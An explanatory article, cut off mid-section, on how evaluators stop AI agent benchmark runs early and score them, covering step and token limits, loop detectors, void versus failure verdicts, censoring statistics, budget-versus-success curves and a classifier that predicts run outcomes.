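# Stopping AI agent runs early and judging their results

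## What does it mean to end an agent run early and give it a verdict?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files and run commands. It looks at the result of each action and then chooses its next step. Evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring each one, and usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. An evaluator can mark an exam question after the model answers once, but an agent may work for a hundred steps before there is anything to mark. Many attempts end before then because the money runs out, a server crashes or the person watching decides that the attempt is hopeless, and someone has to decide how to count them.

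A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Early termination is ending a run before the agent has finished and normal scoring has taken place. A verdict is the result the evaluator records for the run: success, failure or void. The evaluator either drops a void run from the score or repeats it. Adjudication is settling the verdict by judgment when the automatic score is missing or in dispute.

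### One run, from instruction to score

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making agent tests cheaper, describes a run that began with a real bug report about an open-source code library. One function returned file paths with backslashes instead of the forward slashes described in its documentation. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it changed a single line of the source code and did not change the source again. It kept testing until step 45, then stopped, and its patch resolved the task.

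Two pieces of machinery produced those 45 steps. The model wrote the requests ("open this file", "run this script"), and the harness, the software around the model, carried them out, passed back the results and enforced the limits. A limit is the most steps, time, money or tokens that a run may use, tokens being the short chunks of text in which providers measure and bill a model's reading and writing. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. The company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and 95% after a researcher had fixed grading faults and moved it to a less restrictive harness. (Both changes went into that jump, so it does not show how much the harness alone was worth.)

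A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and their results. Scoring usually considers only the end state. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, runs the project's own tests on the agent's patch, and the patch passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks. Shi and colleagues write a run as a sequence of events e₁, …, e_T, each an action with its result, and use y for the score of 1 or 0 that the benchmark assigns after step T. Anyone who stops the run at an earlier step k has to determine y another way.

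In the path-bug run, an observer who had the correct solution could easily have stopped the agent at step 23 and given the same verdict for roughly half the cost. An observer without the solution would have seen a plausible one-line edit that the agent was still checking.

### Why evaluators stop early

The main reason to end an agent run early is to save money. In June 2026, one pass over SWE-bench Verified, meaning one attempt at each of its 500 tasks, cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shi and colleagues took these figures from a public leaderboard that OpenHands (2026), the maker of an open-source coding agent, had launched that January to track cost and running time alongside ability. These passes cost less than two dollars per run, but other benchmarks can cost more. A pass over the 517 tasks in SWE-bench Multimodal cost between $641 and $2,270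 with the same three models. Google's benchmark for Android programming has only 30 tasks, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, but Android Developers put the average cost at about $1,575 a pass with Claude Sonnet 5.5, or about $52 a task, and about $100 a pass with GPT 6.1 Sol.

A team that adjusts its prompts or harness reruns the benchmark after each change, dozens of times in one development cycle. Thirty passes at $760 each cost $22,800. Costs also add up in broad comparisons such as the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, whose 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000.

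The cost of running agents depends as much on the length of the runs as on their number. In the coding runs that Anthropic described for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one took 12 steps, some took more than 100 turns, and others continued until the model had filled its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Each step typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, so late steps tend to cost more than early ones, even when the run is making no progress.

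### Seven ways a run can end

A run ordinarily ends when the agent declares itself finished. In a common SWE-bench setup that the evaluation toolkit EvalScope documents, the agent submits its work by printing a fixed end marker followed by its patch. An agent can declare itself finished without having solved the task. nilenso's *Reference Tables* break down 2,920 runs by four models from 2025 on SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted a patch cleanly in 643 of its 730 runs and resolved 319 tasks in all.

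In the same tables, the agent submitted something in 530 of the 2,920 runs but the harness also recorded an error, such as a timeout or an exhausted budget. In another 176, the agent never submitted. These irregular endings make up about a quarter of all runs, but the share varied widely between models, with 12% for Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for GPT-5. A rule for handling them therefore affects some models' scores far more than others'.

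A checker can end the run when it detects success. This suits capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent attacks a practice system to find a hidden string called the flag. In the runs analysed in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The agent could submit as many flags as it liked. Even when the flag is correct, an evaluator may want to record a failure or void the run if the trajectory shows that the agent guessed the flag or found it in a file left there by mistake.

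Setting a limit is the crudest way to end a run early. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can cap a run's clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or cost. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends this because models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of completing, and because some commands hang. Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, using whatever output exists by then, though "nearly always as 'incorrect'". A run stopped this way can still pass. If the path-bug agent had hit a limit at step 30, the correct fix would already have been in the code. A harness that tested the code as it stood would have recorded a success, but one that tested only submitted patches would have recorded a failure.

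A loop detector ends runs that repeat themselves. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, which is on by default, looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result four or more times
- the same action leading to an error three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without progress
- two steps alternating for six or more cycles
- repeated errors from an overfull context window

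Failure is the natural verdict for most of these cases. It is less clearly right for an agent that checks four times whether a slow program has finished and gets the same answer each time. The first rule, read literally, would trigger the detector there too.

Software can also predict the result. Shi and colleagues built a system that estimates at each step of a run how likely success and failure are, and stops the run once either estimate passes a preset threshold. The prediction is then recorded in place of the true score.

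A person may step in instead. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes what an operator can do when an Inspect run has stalled or is wasting tokens. By default, cancelling the run sends the work done so far to the scorer. The operator can also mark the run as an error, or record it as cancelled, which leaves it unscored. The person who decided to stop the run makes this choice, often just after watching the agent struggle. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* adds that the log records such a stop as an operator limit, so a later reader can at least find these runs. If a single command has hung, the operator can cancel only that command and let the agent continue, so the run doesn't need a verdict yet.

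Finally, the infrastructure can fail. A model provider's service may go down, the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works) may crash, or the process may run out of memory. Void seems the natural verdict because the agent did nothing wrong, and Inspect leaves such runs unscored by default. It can also retry them, or score the partial work for benchmarks on which a crash counts as a meaningful result. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if an apparent infrastructure error is really a bug in the agent that only certain tasks trigger, retrying gives the agent extra attempts at those tasks, which may raise its score on them. Retrying can also repeat a hang indefinitely, because each time someone kills the hung process, the retry starts the same runs and they hang again.

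### Success, failure or void

Unlike the other two verdicts, void removes a run from the denominator when accuracy is calculated. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that ended in an error, and one where the grader model gave an unreadable answer. Inspect counts only the correct and incorrect runs, so it reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error occurred while the agent was working, and the evaluator has chosen to score the partial work of such runs, that work may be marked incorrect, which would lower the accuracy to 1/3. An evaluator who counted everything short of a clear success as a failure would report 1/4.

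UK AISI settles many such cases by asking whose output failed. If the agent's answer does not follow the required format, Inspect's standard scorers for extracting answers mark it incorrect. If the grader's answer is unreadable, the run goes unscored, because the grading itself failed. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the cause of the failure, and a timeout may be due to a slow agent, a slow server or both.

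Evaluators also void whole tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that the research organisation leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, for instance because their tests need network access. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Sonnet 3.7 before later moving to all 500. An agent that solves 400 tasks scores 82.6% out of 484 and 80.0% out of 500. Leaving out the same tasks for every agent before anyone has seen a result is fairly harmless, but voiding runs after the results are in lets the evaluator influence the score.

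### Stopping a run and stopping a series of runs

"Early stopping" can refer to deciding when to end a run in progress, what verdict to record for it, or when to stop collecting further runs. The rule for ending a run does not determine its verdict. When a run reaches a 50-step limit, for example, an evaluator can grade the unfinished work, record an automatic failure or void the run.

Inspect's early stopping feature controls only whether further runs start. Evaluators often have an agent attempt each task several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that Inspect can call the evaluator's code before each attempt and use the result to decide whether to skip it, but an attempt that has begun continues to its end. For example, if the agent has solved a task on all of its first three attempts, the evaluator may see little point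 in running the remaining two.

A skipped attempt has no trajectory, so there is nothing to judge. However, running fewer attempts makes the success rate less precise, and deciding when to stop based on the results so far can bias it. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades. Operators can also make the decision to stop by hand. Inspect's "drain" command, which UK AISI recommend for when an operator has seen enough, starts no new runs and lets those under way finish normally. The runs that were never started do not appear in the log, so a reader has to compare the number of completed runs with the number planned to notice that any are missing.

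### What the score estimates

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. It solves 60 within the limit. It would have solved another 15 between step 51 and step 200, and it would never have solved the remaining 25. If unfinished runs count as failures, its score is 60%. If the evaluator had let every run continue, the score would have been 75%. Both scores are correct, but the first estimates how often the agent succeeds within 50 steps, and the second estimates how often it succeeds with no step limit.

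Let S be the step at which a run would first reach a passing result, with S infinite if it never would, and let L be the step limit. (This ignores agents that reach a passing result and then undo it.) The score with the limit estimates P(S ≤ L), the chance of success within L steps. Without the limit, the chance of success is P(S < ∞). The difference is P(L < S < ∞), which is 15 percentage points here.

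Whether a stopped run has the wrong verdict depends on which of these the evaluator means to report. A false failure is a stopped run scored as a failure that would have succeeded, and a false success is one scored as a success that would have failed. If the score is meant only to measure success within 50 steps, the 15 late solvers are true failures. They become false failures if someone reads the 60% as a measure of what the agent can do.

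A company that will pay at most two dollars per task wants to know the agent's success rate under that limit. Someone trying to find out whether an agent could ever carry out a dangerous task wants the success rate without a limit. They cannot observe that rate directly, because every real run has some limit, even if it is only how long the evaluator is willing to wait. Statisticians call the data from unfinished runs censored. If a run was stopped at step 50, the evaluator knows that the agent had not succeeded by then, but not whether it would have succeeded later.

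## Should a run that hits its limit count as a failure?

Evaluators count runs cut off by a limit as failures, exclude them, or report them separately. The right choice depends on whether the score is meant to measure success within the limit or success without one.

### Three ways to count the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50, submits wrong answers to 30 and hits the limit before finishing the other 20. Counting those 20 as failures gives a score of 50%. Excluding them gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. An evaluator can also report all three counts and let readers interpret the 20 unfinished runs.

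Without a limit, the score would be 0.50 + 0.20q, where q is the unknown share of the 20 cut-off runs that would eventually have succeeded. Since q is between 0 and 1, the unlimited success rate on these tasks is between 50% and 70%. Counting the cut-off runs as failures amounts to setting q to 0, while excluding them amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished (q = 0.625).

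The same calculation works for any benchmark. If s of n runs succeed and c are cut off, the success rate without a limit lies between s/n and (s + c)/n, so the width of the range is the share of runs that hit the limit. This range covers only the uncertainty that the limit creates. Generalising from these 100 tasks to others like them also involves sampling error, which is about 10 percentage points either way for a score of 50%.

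Excluding runs that hit the limit is the hardest convention to defend. It gives the wrong success rate within the limit, because the evaluator knows that the 20 runs did not succeed in time, and it matches the success rate without a limit only by coincidence. It also rewards stalling, since an agent that solved ten easy tasks and kept working on the other 90 until the limit would score 100%.

An evaluator who counts cut-off runs as failures must still decide whether to grade the unfinished work first. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, limits most runs to 40 blocks of code and all runs to 90 minutes. The benchmark's usual success check decides the result however a run ends, so a robot that has already done the job passes even if the agent never said it was finished. This seems fairer than an automatic failure when the task is to bring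 about some state of the world. In the example above, the 20 cut-off runs are those whose unfinished work would fail such a check.

Some evaluators include unfinished runs in some measures but not in others. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening an agent's history as it works. It measured success over all runs, but token use, running time and cost over completed runs only. A run that never finished has no finishing time, which is a reason to exclude it, but doing so may leave the most expensive runs out of the cost figures.

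### Why a fixed limit still hides the answer

Statisticians call censoring administrative if someone set the cutoff in advance, regardless of how the individual case was going, as with a 50-step limit. They call it informative if the reason for stopping is connected with the likely outcome. A monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless produces informative censoring, since those runs are probably worse than the ones it leaves alone.

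Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) applied this distinction to agents in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. They wanted to check whether an agent accurately estimates its chance of success at each step, which is difficult when some runs have no known outcome. They write T* for the step at which the outcome would be settled and C for the step at which an outside limit would end the run. The evaluator sees only whichever comes first.

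Their method for handling cut-off runs rests on two assumptions:

- For a given task, C is independent of T*. The limit does not come sooner or later depending on when the run would have been settled.
- Given everything that happened up to the stop, the fact that the run stopped there says nothing more about whether it would have succeeded.

Raghu and colleagues note that fixed limits on steps or computing power fit these assumptions. A monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail violates them.

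Raghu and colleagues' experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, included both kinds of censoring. Of 500 runs with the model Gemma 4 31B, 163 reached an outcome, 145 hit the step limit, and 192 ended because the software could not parse the agent's malformed output. They treated the runs that hit the limit as administratively censored. They excluded the runs with malformed output as informatively censored, because an agent that produces such output is plausibly also less likely to succeed.

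That exclusion suits a study of forecasts, but it would be a poor rule for an ordinary success score. The agent's own output ended those 192 runs, so they would count as incorrect under UK AISI's principle of asking whose output failed. A score based only on the runs that reached an outcome would cover a third of the original 500. Raghu and colleagues recommend that evaluators always disclose their exclusion criteria and what they assume about censoring.

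Calling a stop "administrative" means only that the stop itself carried no information. The evaluator still doesn't know what would have happened next. In many medical studies, patients join at different times, so when the study closes, doctors have followed some for five years and others for one. The patients with five years of data show what tends to happen to similar patients after the first year. But if every agent run stops at step 50, the evaluator has no data about step 51. Even though this limit is entirely administrative, every value of q from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

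The evaluator also cannot assume that the cut-off runs resemble the rest. In WebShop, they averaged 30.0 steps, against 9.88 for completed runs. Raghu and colleagues take this gap as a sign of harder tasks, though part of it arises because only long runs can reach the limit. The agent's average confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups, so it did not help tell them apart.

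Raghu and colleagues define the missing quantity as the share of continuations that would succeed if the run were continued many times from where it stopped. When they have no estimate of this share, they set it to zero and call this a pessimistic approximation. An evaluator who counts cut-off runs as failures makes the same approximation, often without saying so.

### Success, failure and still running

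A single score also doesn't show when runs succeeded. A cumulative incidence curve plots the share of all runs that have reached a particular outcome by each step. Agent runs have two competing outcomes, success and final failure, and a run that reaches one can no longer reach the other. At any step, the share that has succeeded, the share that has failed and the share still running add up to 100%.

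Suppose that, in the 100-run example, 30 runs succeed at step 20, 30 submit wrong answers at step 30, and 20 more succeed at step 40. The remaining 20 reach the limit at step 50.

| Step | Succeeded | Failed for good | Still running | Success according to a simple survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 30 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 40 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| 50 | 50% | 30% | 20% (cut off) | 65% |

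The last column shows how the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, the most familiar tool for censored data, can overstate the success rate. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. An analyst who wants to know how long agents take to succeed might treat every run that ended without success as censored, including those that ended in a wrong answer. At step 40, half of the 40 runs still going succeed. The curve is then calculated as if half of the 30 runs that had already submitted wrong answers would also have succeeded at that step. This adds 15 false successes to the 50 real ones, even though those 30 runs were over and could no longer succeed.

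If every run has the same limit, the evaluator can calculate the cumulative incidence of success up to that limit by counting successes, without a statistical model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to plot success against tokens. Each run on a pass-or-fail task contributes 0 until the number of tokens at which it first succeeds, and 1 from then on. A run that never succeeds stays at 0. The curve is the average over all runs, so runs that gave wrong answers or were cut off stay in the denominator throughout.

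The rules of the test determine what counts as a final failure. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, so one wrong answer did not end it. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, later submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when agents learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Under such rules, some of the 30 wrong answers in the example would have become successes.

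McFadyen and colleagues also gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, but a user without the answer key would not know which submission to pick. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

### Why runs reach their limits

The case for counting cut-off runs as failures is stronger if the agent wasted its budget. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial science agent, many with data files or papers attached. Three AI judges assessed each of the 1,602 runs. A run counted as a success if at least two judges thought the scientist who sent the request would be satisfied without any follow-up.

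The agent's work broke off early in 258 runs (16%), mostly because the conversation had filled the model's context window. None of these runs succeeded. Counting only the runs that ended cleanly would raise the success rate from 40.1% to 47.4%.

Most of that increase would go to weak models. Nemotron 3 Ultra broke off in 64.6% of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8%. These two models account for about four fifths of the total, and two others never broke off. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat these endings as a separate type of failure, because filtering them out would raise the scores of the weakest systems.

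Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both had context windows of about a million tokens, but Gemini never ran out, so window size did not explain the difference. About 26% of Muse Spark's tool calls returned errors, and the judges flagged it for thrashing with its tools in 30.5% of their assessments, compared with 5.1% across all models. Muse Spark used its large context window badly, and it seems fair for a test of agents to penalise that.

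However, the lack of successes among these runs is weak evidence about q, because the judges scored the work as it stood when the run was cut off, and unfinished analyses rarely score well. Run length provides better evidence. For seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower, which Brueckner and colleagues take to mean that long runs are usually stuck. If so, the cut-off runs would have succeeded less often than the others even without a limit, and excluding them would overstate the success rate without a limit. But the cut-off runs averaged only 2.18 out of 10, so they may account for part of the correlation.

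The limit matters less on some benchmarks because agents often stop on their own. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient to get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it from a supplier. Each model attempted each case three times, with at most 150 actions per run. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those, the agent declared the case finished while required work was still open. Another 219 reached the action limit, and the remaining 90 fit neither description.

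The 744 runs that finished early are final failures, and a higher limit would probably not have changed their results. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 46.7% of runs. That figure would have been 57.8% if all 219 runs that hit the limit had eventually reached them too.

The range of possible completion rates without a limit is much wider for some models than for others. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs reached the limit, so its 38.3% completion rate would be the same without one if the agent behaved the same way. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, completed 7.8% of its runs but used all 150 actions in 54% of them, so its rate without a limit could be as high as 62%. General knowledge about struggling agents suggests that the rate would very likely be far lower, but the scores alone don't rule out 62%.

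Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that more actions might help the models that often reach the limit, but they did not test this. They ran a related experiment with Muse Spark 1.2, which used all its actions in a third of its runs. When they gave it a verified route through each case, the share of runs in which it reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. So 150 actions were enough for nearly every case if the agent knew what to do. With a higher limit, it might have found more of the routes itself, or it might have kept searching without finding them.

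### What happens when the limit is lifted

A direct way to measure the effect of a limit is to let agents continue past it. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this. The agents had to process millions of items, such as product listings, which were too many to send to a large model one at a time. A successful agent would build something cheaper, such as a small specialised model, and apply it to the whole set. Ten models attempted three such tasks twice each, with limits of ten hours and 5 million tokens per run, counting more expensive tokens more heavily. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file of answers.

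Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs. The agents still saw the budget in their instructions, but the harness no longer enforced it. The researchers compared each run with the same model's performance when it answered a sample of items one by one. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs fell clearly below that level, and the count dropped to 47 when the reruns replaced the 21 original runs.

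That count doesn't show how large some of the improvements were. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On another task, judging how relevant products were to a shopper's search, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached about half its usual level.

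The reruns are weaker evidence than they look because each started from scratch, so they don't show how the original runs would have continued. Sonthalia and colleagues also repeated only the runs that had hit the limit. Some of those were probably unlucky, and a second attempt at an unlucky run tends to go better even with the same limit. Repeating the 21 runs with the limit still in place would have shown how much of the improvement came from chance.

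In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete tasks in astronomy and genomics using specialised scientific models. Of 8,640 runs, 19.3% ran out of time. The share ranged from about 5% on astronomy questions to 38% on predicting how RNA folds. The researchers gave these runs no score. They combined two of the three conventions, reporting completion rates separately and averaging the scores of completed runs only.

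More time raised the completion rate but lowered the average score for the small and medium-sized models, while it raised both for the largest model. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time may let a weaker agent continue an unproductive approach until it has something to submit.

Excluding unfinished runs could produce the same pattern even if extra time did no harm. Suppose 40 of 100 runs finish within five minutes and average 0.8, and another 40 need twenty minutes and average 0.5. Raising the limit from five to twenty minutes lowers the average score of completed runs from 0.80 to 0.65, although no run got worse. If unfinished runs count as zero, the average rises from 0.32 to 0.52. Wiedmann and colleagues found that their pattern largely held when they compared only configurations that completed under every time limit. That comparison reduces the problem but does not remove it,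 because a configuration's slow runs may still differ from its fast ones.

### Success as a function of budget

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single limit by plotting success against budget. One set of long runs is enough for the whole curve, because the evaluator can record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded and calculate the score under any lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers attacking and defending computer systems, recommends comparing budgets this way because the model, tasks and runs stay the same. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. That is doubtful when agents can see their remaining budget, as they could in BABA-Bench, since they may plan differently or hurry towards the end.

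McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI measured such curves for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, running each model ten times on each task. They compared success at the budgets other evaluators typically use with success at much higher ones. Where the typical budgets covered a range, they used its upper end for the comparison.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
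|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4, in the benchmark's own points |

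Treating the typical score as "success with far more tokens" instead of "success within the limit" makes almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. It makes a large difference on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench is harder to interpret because the extended limit was only about a third higher than the typical one, and all six models were still improving when they reached it.

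The gains from larger budgets are clearest in cybersecurity. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models on their own private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less. UK AISI dates the change to models released since November 2025, and says that earlier ones often stopped improving because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

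A later post, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, helps explain why the curves keep rising. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Excluding cut-off runs therefore removes mostly long, hard tasks from the score, which is another reason not to exclude them.

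The same post reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This fits the small software gains in the table, because those start from limits of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens.

Other results show little benefit from more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) used existing runs to simulate a range of token limits. A much larger token budget made almost no difference for one unnamed model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, although most of the tasks that the tested models could solve came from an easier benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate*, published six months later, found that success on Cybench did rise with budget, but runs that used more tokens did not necessarily do better on a test of defending networks. The Cybench results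 may differ because different models were tested, which would fit UK AISI's account. In any case, an evaluator can't assume that the relationship between budget and success for one model and task set holds for another.

### A fair test or a measure of spending?

Limits keep tests affordable. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, and always less than $60. That is manageable for one run, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Because the curves are logarithmic, each further gain of the same size also requires doubling the budget.

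Irregular proposes choosing a limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that hardly any run succeeds, falls as the limit rises, and then rises again as more of the money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants solutions cheaply. It does not show the most the agent can do, because a higher limit may produce more successes at a higher cost than the average so far.

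Equal limits also help keep readers from crediting a system's design with gains that came from using more tokens. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines web-browsing agents with added components that store memories or reusable skills, which use extra tokens because they make extra calls to the model. When a plain agent could use a similar number of tokens to take more steps in the browser, much of the advantage of the added components disappeared. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the plain agent had the best average success rate with all three models tested.

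Models with the same limit can still differ in spending, however. Every model in BABA-Bench had a limit of 150 actions, but Claude Opus 5 cost $5.46 per run on average and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20. Opus reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of runs and Luna in 44.0%. At equal cost, Luna could have had about 27 attempts for each Opus attempt.

A strict limit can also hide differences in ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. UK AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that would take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing a task that would take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget.

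Even so, UK AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking that trend. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it did this to keep results comparable, and because with a higher limit models would succeed too often for it to calculate the task length. A low limit is reasonable for this purpose, as long as nobody reads the result as the most that a model can do.

The convention matters most when a score informs a safety decision. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous ability. In the 100-run example, someone who has to rule out a dangerous ability should start from 70% and lower that figure only with evidence about what the 20 unfinished runs would have done.

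## Can software predict a run's result well enough to stop it?

Prediction software stops a run once the result looks settled, unlike a fixed limit, which ends every run at the same point however well the agent is doing. On benchmarks that many agents have already attempted, stopping runs this way cuts the total number of steps by about a fifth to a quarter and changes scores by one or two percentage points. The predictions are less reliable for agents that work in an unfamiliar way, and much of their accuracy may come from information about which tasks are hard.

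### Rules for repeated actions

The simplest way to predict a run's result is with a fixed rule. *WebArena* (2023), which introduced the web-browsing benchmark, gave agents up to 30 steps. It ended a run sooner if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same view of a page or produced three invalid actions in a row, on the grounds that such runs usually fail. The OpenHands loop detector still uses nearly the same limit, four identical results. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) kept both WebArena rules, although about 21% of the original WebArena agent's actions were repeats.

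An invalid action can be a formatting slip. In one run from the 2026 paper, the agent decided to scroll, but its output did not follow the required format, so the harness did nothing. Three such slips in a row end the run, even if the agent chose a sensible action each time. To allow for this, WebArena's developers gave one of their three models, Google's text-bison-001, up to ten retries to produce a valid action. The retries kept its runs going but made the rule more lenient for that model than for the other two.

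Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested whether runs could recover after three invalid responses in a row, the point at which their harness normally ended them. In 20 runs on four hard bugs, they kept the agent's files, cleared its conversation and let it continue. The agent needed this rescue in 18 of the 20 runs and solved none of the tasks, while 1 of 20 ordinary runs succeeded. The rescued runs also cost 57% more on average. On these tasks, the rule mostly ended runs that would have failed anyway. But the agent had rarely solved these tasks before, so the result is weak evidence about easier ones.

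OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lets agent developers relax its rule against repetition for a particular tool, which helps when repetition is harmless. It can also hand the next turn to a stronger model. That may be useful in a product, but an evaluator should not score the resulting run as the weaker model's own work.

### How EarlyEval makes a prediction

EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues' system, learns which situations lead to success or failure. To do this, it needs other agents' completed runs on the same benchmark, with their final scores. Shi and colleagues make prefixes from each run of T steps, containing the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T steps, and label every prefix with the run's final result. A prefix that ends at step 10 of a failed run therefore counts as an example of failure, even if the agent had done nothing wrong by then. Each prefix has a weight of 1/(T + 1), so a long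 run counts no more than a short one.

The software then turns each prefix into as many as 517 numbers, called features, of three kinds:

- Behavioural features describe how the agent is working, for example how many files it has opened, how long ago it last made an edit and whether it is repeating itself.
- Textual features summarise the wording of the task, the agent's actions and the output it received.
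- Reference-solution features describe the correct solution and measure how far the agent has touched the same files, functions and tests. Of the three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used, only SWE-bench Verified publishes the solutions that these features require.

One classifier uses the features to estimate the chance of success, p₊, and another estimates the chance of failure, p₋. Both are large collections of decision trees, which can score a prefix in under a millisecond. A small language model that Shi and colleagues trained for the same job stopped fewer runs and was less accurate, and it would add a compute-intensive calculation to every step.

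The classifiers' raw scores are not reliable probabilities, so Shi and colleagues calibrate them with the formula p = σ(m · logit(ŝ) + c). Here p is the corrected probability of success, ŝ is the raw score, logit(ŝ) is ln(ŝ/(1 − ŝ)), σ is the logistic function, which reverses the logit, and m and c are constants fitted to the results of runs they set aside from training. If calibration works, about 90% of the prefixes with a predicted 0.9 chance of success come from runs that succeed.

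The success and failure estimates each have their own threshold. If neither estimate reaches its threshold, the run finishes and the benchmark scores it as usual. Shi and colleagues argue that separate classifiers let evidence of success and failure build up independently. But the failure classifier's target is the reverse of the success classifier's, so a single estimate with a high and a low threshold might give similar results. They did not test this, as all their alternatives also used two classifiers.

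### Savings and accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on 21,678 recorded runs: 7,805 from 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 6,757 from 37 agents on TerminalBench, and 7,116 from 22 agents on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that require agents to use many software tools. An agent here means one model in one harness. To imitate the arrival of a new agent, they left one agent out of training, applied the classifiers to its runs, and repeated this for every agent. The training data still included other agents' attempts at the same tasks.

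The results on SWE-bench Verified show the tradeoff between savings and accuracy at different thresholds. Precision is the share of runs stopped with a given verdict that would have ended that way if allowed to finish. The last column gives the average size of the change in an agent's score, whether up or down.

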